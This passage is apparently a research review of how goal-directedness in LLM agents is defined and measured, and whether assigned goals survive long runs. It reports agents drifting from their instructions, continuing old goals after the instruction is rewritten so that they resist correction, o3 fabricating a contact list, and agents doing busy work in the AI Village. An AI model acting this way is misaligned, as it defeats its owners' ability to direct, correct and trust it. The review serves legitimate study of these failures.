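One objection to much of this evidence is that the agents failed because they lacked an ability. A person who makes a mistake while adding up 2,000 numbers still wants the right total. The failures on the running sums, the ledger and the questions about changed facts all fit this explanation, and Serval states that the experiment does not measure goals. These results show that an agent may fail to reach a goal over a long run, but not that it stops pursuing the goal. They should matter less as models improve.

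One answer is that it makes little practical difference why an agent loses track of its plan. An agent that can't keep track of a plan for a month can't carry out a month-long plan, whether the plan is someone else's or its own. If long runs do make behaviour more random, that is some comfort to anyone worried about agents secretly working towards a goal for weeks. But that comfort would end if developers fixed the weakness, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

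*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests a way to tell the cases apart. A researcher takes a run that went wrong and puts the relevant goal or rule back into the prompt just before the bad decision. If the agent now acts well, it had lost information. If it still acts badly after getting every chance to look up what it needs, the fault is more likely in its values. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the errors that increase with run length. In Chen's experiment, which is close to this test, the agent complied again as soon as the rule was restored. The model's readiness to follow the rule had therefore not changed, but the system as a whole had stopped pursuing what its owner asked for.

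Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate abandoning a plan from losing track of the objects it concerns. Agents played a puzzle game with a plan that ordinary code stored outside the model and presented to it. When Arjmandi removed this store, the rate at which agents departed from the plan rose from 0 to 100%, while errors about objects stayed at zero. But without the store, the agents never saw the plan. The software worked out what the plan would have been and compared their moves with it, so an agent could count as abandoning a plan it had never read. The result also rests on two usable runs of one game, and no agent completed a level. It shows how much one design depended on its external plan, but it is little evidence about whether agents give up goals they can still see.

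The safety questionnaires bear more directly on whether a model has goals of its own. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer differed in nearly every sample. This is evidence against the model having a settled wish to keep running, or at least one it would state. But the questionnaires test single answers rather than long runs. Tests in which an agent trades stocks for a client while facing competing aims are a better guide to what happens to an assigned goal.

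The remedies also work on any goal, whoever wrote it. Pinning a text, repeating it before each message and tracking which facts have changed would all help the bakery agent keep to the baker's minimum of 50 bags. They would also help it keep to its own line about staying on good terms with the mill, if the harness pinned the whole memory file without anyone reading it.

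## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

Pinning the whole memory file would probably make the bakery agent's behaviour steadier. Whether it would make the agent more goal-directed depends on what "goal-directed" means, and the four views start from different definitions. Some researchers measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Others measure how much of its ability the system puts into a goal, or look for signs of a goal inside the model. The same memory file can raise one of these measures without changing another.

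### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Most measures based on behaviour build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what you know about the thing's material. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended. For example, you can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

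For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact to look for. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room, even though it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believed it was already there. That story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. For people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

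A simple thermostat barely qualifies as goal-directed. Dennett imagines improving one until it can see people shivering, work out from a map that it is probably somewhere cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The original device could equally control the water level in a tank, but each addition ties it more closely to heating this particular room. A harness similarly ties a language model to a particular job when it adds tools, timers and a file about one bakery. On Dennett's account, a description of the system in terms of goals should then become more specific and more useful. The cybernetic view implies roughly the same.

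Memory also changes which beliefs an observer should attribute to a system. Dennett's rule of thumb is that a system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far. For a stateless model, that experience is whatever the prompt contains. With a memory file, it also includes stored facts, such as the price the mill charged in March. An observer will therefore predict the agent's next order better by attributing more knowledge to it but the same goals.

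### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its next action from what it has received and done so far. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it takes the best action towards that goal except for occasional mistakes. An observer then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description. If D is the average probability over all the device rules considered, G is the average over all the goals, and the observer starts out undecided, then

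P(agent | behaviour) = G / (D + G).

To try this out, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. Their published likelihoods give these approximate odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
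| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to get there. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. A device rule explained this path better than an agent description with a single fixed goal, but an agent description that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it much better than the device rule. Someone who watches a long deployment and assumes that the goal never changes could therefore mistake an agent that has changed its goal for one that has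 none.

The result also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. An observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times as common as agents would end up undecided about the trip to the magenta balloon, at just under even odds. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They also give an example that counts against a simple link between memory and goals. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that picks a move from the position on the board. The network is entirely reactive and can play at a high level without search, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than any list of its weights. A stateless system can therefore look strongly goal-directed. Memory might make device rules longer by making behavior depend on the past. A rule that covers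 everything the bakery agent does with six months of notes would be enormous, while "keep 40 bags" would still be short. But if the notes only led the agent to place the same order every fortnight, the device description would again be the better one.

### How much a goal helps to predict

Orseau and colleagues' formula gives the probability that something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of the degree to which something is an agent, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much a goal improves predictions of a system's choices over random guessing.

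The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For a single choice among n options, the observer predicts that the system will choose action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a | s) = exp(β·E[U | a, s]) / (the sum of the same expression over all n options).

The number β says how strongly the system favours good outcomes. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always chooses the best option. Among all the behaviours that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random (it has maximum entropy), so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. The observer picks the β that fits best and compares the result with guessing:

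MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the observer adds up the terms and takes later consequences into account.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best β is log 2, which predicts 80%. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

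Doubling all the utilities leaves the goal-directedness score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Success at an easy goal also counts for less. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world with a cliff, the score of the best possible behaviour fell because more ways of acting would have succeeded.

Memory can raise this score without any change in how hard a system tries. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese on Monday but can only move on Tuesday, when the cheese is out of sight. Without memory it has to guess, so its score is zero whatever it does. With memory it can choose the correct side 80% of the time and score 0.19. Running for longer also raises the total. If the mouse makes ten such choices, it scores about 1.9, because an observer has seen ten times as much evidence. Researchers comparing an agent that runs for an hour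 with one that runs for a month would have to divide each score by the number of choices. Otherwise, continuous operation would make an agent look more goal-directed by definition.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. Almost any system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. For an agent that takes instructions, the instruction has to be part of the goal. Otherwise, an agent that buys flour when told to buy flour and sugar when told to buy sugar would seem only weakly directed towards buying either. The score may also be misleadingly low if the researcher overlooks a goal the agent is pursuing, such as favouring a particular mill.

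By one of their theorems, if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose the bakery agent could get flour only by keeping good relations with the mill. By this measure, it would seem to care about those relations at least as much as about the flour, even if it valued them only as a means. Finding out whether it did would require observing the agent in a different situation, such as one where the baker no longer needs flour.

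### How much of its ability a model uses

Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, later helped to develop a measure that separates trying from succeeding. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In symbols,

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

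where R is the model's actual score on a task, R₀ is the score from random choices, and R* is the best score that something with the model's abilities could achieve. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor and it fails the task. A model that does no better than chance gets 0. A result above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

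R* is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the model on small pieces of a task. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the builder made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of those towers was R*.

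In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while one action in five went wrong and Wikipedia passages interrupted them at random. The hardest task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. The shortfall was clearest in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a ratio of 1, which would mean full use of their abilities, and their remaining shortfall could have been due to chance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building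 a configuration it was given but did no better than other models when it also had to plan one, so its ratio was lower than that of some models that were worse at building.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the ratio reflects a fairly general property of the model. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below R*.

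These models are old, and none had a memory or an elaborate harness, so the results are weak evidence about an always-on agent in late 2026. The method also assumes that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones. If a model makes too little effort on the small tasks too, R* will be too low and the ratio too high. The ratio also measures only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may have stopped measuring to be brief, a possibility Everitt and colleagues mention. That would fit the deflationary view, on which training supplies aims that compete with the instruction.

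### What the ratio does when memory arrives

Suppose the baker scores the agent from 0 to 100 on how well it keeps the shop in flour at a fair price. Random orders would score 20. Without memory, the agent could score 80 if it used all its abilities, but it actually scores 50. Its goal-directedness is

(50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5.

The baker now gives it a memory file. With old prices and delivery times to hand, it could score 100, and it actually scores 60:

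(60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5.

The shop is better off, but the agent still uses only half of what it could. It might look up last month's price but not which mill delivered late. Memory can therefore raise performance without raising goal-directedness. If the agent had ignored the file and still scored 50, the ratio would have fallen to 0.375, because the agent would have left a new ability unused. The ratio would rise only if the agent scored more than 60.

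Someone who kept the old ceiling of 80 would calculate (60 − 20) / (80 − 20) ≈ 0.67 and wrongly conclude that memory had made the agent more determined. A better score after adding memory is therefore weak evidence for the cybernetic view, or for the view that memory lets agents form goals, unless researchers also measure how far memory raised the ceiling. They could ask the agent, as a separate task, to find a past price in its notes, and then check whether it looks up the price unprompted while placing an order.

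Over long runs, the ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to effort. If compaction removes the new minimum of 50 bags from the agent's context, the agent will score badly on a goal it can no longer read. Everitt and colleagues checked that long prompts did not explain their results. Applying their method to a month of work would also require checking for lost information.

The ratio measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. Measuring how stable the goal is requires a different kind of test, such as the goal drift score that researchers use for long runs. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another test, by Chiappetta and Mahari, which rates whether a system forms a stable goal and keeps to it across turns when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The lowest rating is for a system that has no representation of a goal and is purely reactive. AlphaGo's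 move-picking network is hard to rate on this scale because it is reactive but pursues a win very consistently.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behaviour alone cannot always show whether a system lacked a goal or misread its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internal representations. In the tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through mazes on square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, choosing one step at a time with the whole grid visible at each step.

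The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not just following a habit such as preferring to go right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that this interfered with pursuing the goal in the prompt.

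The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% of cells correctly. They placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The result was a rough map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's apparent lapses were sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the maze.

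That figure probably overstates the case somewhat. There are only four possible moves, and more than one can be right, so some wrong moves would fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real maze better overall than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%), which suggests the model had information the probes missed.

Arghal and colleagues could also decode some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. A probe using the model's activity from before it reasoned got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It is less certain that the model used this information. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they did it across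 all layers at once. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

The researchers let the model see the whole maze partly so that memory would not affect the results. They had found that language models, including the leading ones, did badly in partly visible mazes and often retraced their steps. A natural follow-up would repeat the study in partly visible mazes, with and without a memory file. If the file corrected the model's map and the wrong moves disappeared, memory would have improved the model's information. If the model still chased useless keys despite having a perfect map, the problem would be its goals.

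### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this sort can be objective. One difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. When a mouse runs to some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and the same run fits each description. Nor does the run show whether the mouse will still want the cheese tomorrow. The bakery agent's orders would likewise fit the goal of having 40 bags in the storeroom, having the number 40 in the stock file, or avoiding complaints from the baker.

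Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Anyone measuring the bakery agent would routinely face this problem, because the agent haggles with mills all day.

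Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework chosen to describe it.

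The experiment is the weakest part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument. It shows that one way of reading raw weights failed, and they admit that the classifiers may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues instead read a model's activity while it worked, and they recovered a rough map and parts of a plan.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that to call something an agent, one must first decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can appear to have 20 degrees as its goal. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change. People who disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can develop new goals may partly be disagreeing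 about what counts as adapting.

More than forty years ago, Dennett gave the best reply to the claim that goals and beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, without needing to think of him as wanting anything. The Martians would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements and the market would have reacted in the same way. According to Dennett, people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

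This reply seems sufficient in most cases for the question about memory. Researchers can state in advance which goals they will consider, where the agent's boundary lies and which situations they will test, and then compare the agent with and without its memory file. Two people who disagree about whether thermostats have goals should still get the same result. Researchers can also distinguish between many of the rival descriptions by experiment, much as Powers did by disturbing things and seeing which ones people restored. For example, if somebody puts a false number in the stock file while the storeroom is full, an agent that aims to keep bags in stock and can check the shelves will behave differently from one that aims at the number in the file.

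The reply does not help with goals that no one thought to test, or with situations unlike any seen so far. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions only because it usually coincides with the real one. Safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar conditions, so a good score in ordinary use is not enough for them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, though they concede that people may soon use agents in ways the simulations did not cover.

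### The model or the whole agent

The most important assumption here is where to draw the boundary of the system being tested. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats that system as a combination of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user who delegates the task. Changing H can change the outcome a great deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. These scores measure performance, so they don't show whether the better harness gave the model more ability or got it to use more of the ability it had.

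Some researchers conclude that the model is the wrong thing to measure. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory and harnesses, holds that agency does not lie in the model alone and arises from its coupling with the system around it. An invented case shows how much depends on this. Suppose researchers save a large set of prompts from the bakery and measure how fully the model uses its abilities on each. On prompts that contain useful notes the average ratio is 0.7, and on prompts without notes it is 0.4. Adding a memory file doesn't change either number, because the weights are the same and so are the prompts. But it does change which prompts the model receives. If the share with notes rises from 10% to 90%, and every prompt counts equally, the average in actual use goes from

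0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43

to

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67.

The agent has become more goal-directed, although the model has not. Supporters of the deflationary and cybernetic views could both cite this case as proof.

For most practical purposes, the whole agent seems the better unit to measure, because the baker and anyone who tries to stop the agent have to deal with what it does. But measuring the whole agent does not show what to change if the agent goes wrong. To find that out, researchers have to vary one part at a time, by running the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness.

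The choice of boundary also affects whether a goal counts as the agent's own. An agent that protects its friendship with the mill is acting on its own earlier decision if the memory file lies inside the boundary, but if the file lies outside, the model is following text it happened to write. Abel and colleagues would say that neither choice is required.

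## Whether an assigned goal survives a long run

Where an agent's boundary lies matters less when a person has written the goal down, because anyone can compare the instruction with what the agent is doing weeks later. Researchers have done this in simulations where another aim competes with the agent's instruction, and observers have done it more loosely in public projects where agents work on assigned goals for months.

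### A fund manager with two incompatible goals

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested agents that managed investments for a fictional fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received a budget and current prices, then used tools to buy and sell stocks. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups so that buying for one goal meant neglecting the other. They chose trading partly because purchases show what an agent is pursuing, whatever it says about itself.

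Each agent also did a baseline run with nothing to distract it. Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that it put into stocks serving the assigned goal in that run, and φ_e the share in the test run. Then

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if φ_e is larger.

In the paper's example, an agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test, so it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score for inaction covers stocks that the agent should have sold but kept. If such stocks made up 30% of its final portfolio in the test and 5% in the baseline run, that score would be 0.25.

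The baseline keeps the score from counting an agent's usual errors as drift, so an agent that always misallocates a fifth of its budget would score zero. But random variation can raise the average a little, because movement towards the goal counts as zero instead of as a negative number. If half of an agent's runs were 0.1 above the baseline and half were 0.1 below, its average score would be 0.05 without any real drift, so a very low score is weak evidence of drift.

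Arike and colleagues first put the agents under pressure for 30 quarters with news about successful competitors, complaints from stakeholders and distracting questions on unrelated subjects. Once an agent began to drift, it also received articles praising the fund's new direction. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one. E-mails caused the most drift when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance toward pension funds, and less when they made blunt demands.

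Giving way under the plain prompt may not have been a failure. A human fund manager whose stakeholders all complained about pollution might reasonably conclude that they no longer wanted profit regardless of the pollution it caused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the test, drifted most from the profit goal under the plain prompt, and the stronger wording made a larger relative difference to them than to the weaker models. They may have been interpreting an incomplete instruction more than failing to follow it.

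That excuse doesn't apply to the goal-switching test, where the prompt told the agent to pursue profit only until the fund held $5 billion in assets, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The fund took between 2 and 64 quarters to reach this threshold, and the agent had to check for itself when it had. The longer agents had pursued profit, the more they tended to continue after the threshold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and roughly 90,000 tokens. Its one notable lapse was failing to sell old stocks in the hardest version, where its drift score was 0.72. The other models were also generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

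At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was generally following. GPT-4o mini usually named a mixed or wrong goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right one. The answers matched the scores well, which makes it less likely that the drifting agents were pursuing the right goal but trading badly.

### What the agents were copying

The instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout, so these agents had not lost it the way an agent loses a rule during compaction. To look for other causes, Arike and colleagues changed what the agent read before the switch.

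| What the agent read before the switch | Effect of a longer first phase |
|---|---|
| Its own record of pursuing profit | Drift rose in most models |
| One token repeated to the same length | Drift stayed much lower, with one exception |
| The usual messages, with its own replies replaced by random strings | Drift rose |
| Nothing except the system prompt, with its portfolio intact | No rise in drift |

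Filler of the same length did much less harm, so distance from the instruction explains little. A more likely cause is pattern-matching: the model continues whatever it has apparently been doing. The test with random strings is only suggestive evidence for this, as the researchers acknowledge, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. "Goal drift" is also an odd term for a model's failure to use its tools after reading pages of gibberish attributed to it.

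Emptying the context is the more convincing test. The agent had the same instruction and complicated portfolio but no record of its earlier trades, and a longer first phase no longer made it drift from its goal. This suggests that the agent had drifted because it could read what it had done in earlier quarters, not simply because many quarters had passed.

Arike and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude, and Claude bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences could have been due to chance, and a large gap between the models remained. All four models are now long out of date, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later frontier models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

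### Newer models can inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to Apex Capital with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. Their score depends on what the agent currently holds, so an agent that lapses and then recovers can get back to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B,

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and B the total budget. An agent with $10 million that puts 7 million into the right stocks, puts 1 million into the wrong ones and leaves the rest in cash scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

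GPT-4o mini drifted from its profit goal over 30 quarters of pressure to give it up, while the newer models showed almost zero drift. All the models had the same prompt and received the same kinds of messages, so the improvement must have come from the models themselves.

Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model take over for ten more quarters. The new model read the whole transcript as if it were its own. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had been steady in their own runs, but here they mostly continued the drift. In one run, Qwen3 wrote about "our commitment to sustainability" although its instructions told it to ignore emissions. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the assigned goal but pursued it incompletely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal.

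In a harder version, GPT-4o mini was supposed to cut emissions for 32 quarters and then pursue profit for ten. The newer models then took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. Qwen3 did the same in a run of its own. It called two holdings prime candidates for sale but kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered a sale, although the prompt told it to use all its funds, including existing investments.

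Failing to sell seems more like pursuing the right goal weakly than pursuing a wrong one. The run in which Qwen3 adopted sustainability is a better example of drift. The evidence for such takeovers under pressure also comes from a single GPT-4o mini transcript, and most models behaved quite differently between runs.

Putting the system prompt above other messages is apparently a different skill from resisting a bad example in the model's own history. Menon and colleagues tested whether the two go together by placing a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most easily misled by GPT-4o mini's transcript. Both versions of Gemini mostly obeyed the user.

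The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition. Most of the newer models did this for 45 steps, even as they received reports of patients dying. Most also recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent that drifted in this test would have treated the sickest patients first, so a low drift score means that an agent followed its instructions, which is not always what people would want.

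Inherited drift could easily happen outside a simulation, because a company may replace the model in a running agent but keep the agent's files. If the bakery's old model had drifted into buying flour from only one mill, the new model would start by reading months of orders to that mill.

### An agent that does not notice a new instruction

In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions and let the same model continue for ten quarters with its transcript intact. GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it used reasoning, and in one run it wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Without reasoning, it consistently kept buying for profit, as did Qwen3.

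The agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters because that was its mandate at the time. But each call contains only the current system prompt, so nothing showed the model that its instructions had changed. Its input was an order to cut emissions, followed by records of 15 quarters in which it had done the reverse. It could treat those records as mistakes or as a better guide to its job than the prompt. The researchers encouraged the second interpretation by applying pressure against the current goal in both phases, so after the change the messages also pushed the agent towards profit.

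An agent that keeps buying for profit after its prompt is rewritten has departed from its newly assigned goal, and Menon and colleagues treat this as drift. Yet Qwen3's original goal was extremely stable, since the model kept pursuing profit after the instruction to do so had disappeared. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither explains the behavior. In cybernetic terms, the transcript seems to have replaced the system prompt as the reference value, the target a system steers toward.

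This also makes the good results under pressure a little less impressive. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can resist steady pressure by repeating its first few answers. A model that copies its history will appear to follow its assigned goal if it started well, but not if it took over from a model that went wrong. Thirty quarters without drift could therefore come from either copying or commitment to the instruction, and a test can distinguish them only if repeating past actions becomes the wrong thing to do.

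An agent that is too stable in this way could be harder to correct than one that drifts. The baker can normally redirect the bakery agent by editing its standing instruction, but an agent that follows its transcript might ignore the edit. Starting a new session would remove the transcript and probably solve the problem, but it might not if the agent's memory file described the same months of conduct. Menon and colleagues likewise warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

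### Assigned goals in the AI Village

The AI Village, a public project whose agents work together every weekday, gives its agents much vaguer goals than simulated trading, which offers two clear options every quarter. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports on 19 models that worked on 16 assigned goals between April and December of that year, for 20 to 80 hours each. The goals included raising money for charity, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty. Each agent had its own computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. The project grew from four agents working two hours a day to about ten working four or five hours. The public could join the chat and help until the organisers closed it to them partway through the merchandise contest. After that, the organisers intervened mainly to set new goals or help agents that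 were stuck.

Nobody calculated a drift score, so the evidence is observers' accounts of what the agents did. OpenAI's o3 regularly left its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and both o3 and GPT-5 sometimes did so for weeks. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the harness repeated the goal in every prompt. o3 also invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents treated the list as real and lost more than eight hours to it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as though it were trapped and published a plea for help, but it was only clicking in the wrong places.

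Models released later in the year stayed on task for longer. GPT-5.2 did not show o3's habits, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long the Village's most reliable agent, played 8. But even late in the year, agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks.

GPT-5's poor record is surprising, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 were the steadiest models at Apex Capital. Differences between these models may partly explain this, but the goals were also very different. A trading agent can easily see which stock serves its goal, but an agent asked to reduce global poverty must decide what would count as progress, and a spreadsheet about poverty can look like progress. The trading simulation therefore probably underestimates how often an agent with a vague goal will do work that doesn't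 advance it.

Tekofsky warns that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept recording faults in the software it was using, so it expected its next misclick to be a fault too. A fresh copy might never have developed this habit. Similarly, o3's weeks of spreadsheets could have come from its training or from its notes. GPT-5 did the same with a separate memory, which points towards OpenAI's training, but the two agents shared a chat and could have influenced each other. Tekofsky therefore presents these events as proof that such behaviour can happen, not as measurements of how often it does.

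### The Village in 2026

The agents ran another charity fundraiser in 2026 and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a smaller human audience. Viewers had given most of the money in the first fundraiser, but by the second they could no longer join the chat. AI agents were also less of a novelty. The agents did more impressive work than in 2025, including several websites and a promotional video, so the amount raised is weak evidence of whether they kept to their goal.

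The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which are not an obvious source of donations. An agent running a Claude Opus model joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's own history, a new kind of busy work. Much of the agents' effort went into activity that only resembled fundraising, though they had not abandoned the fundraiser for another goal.

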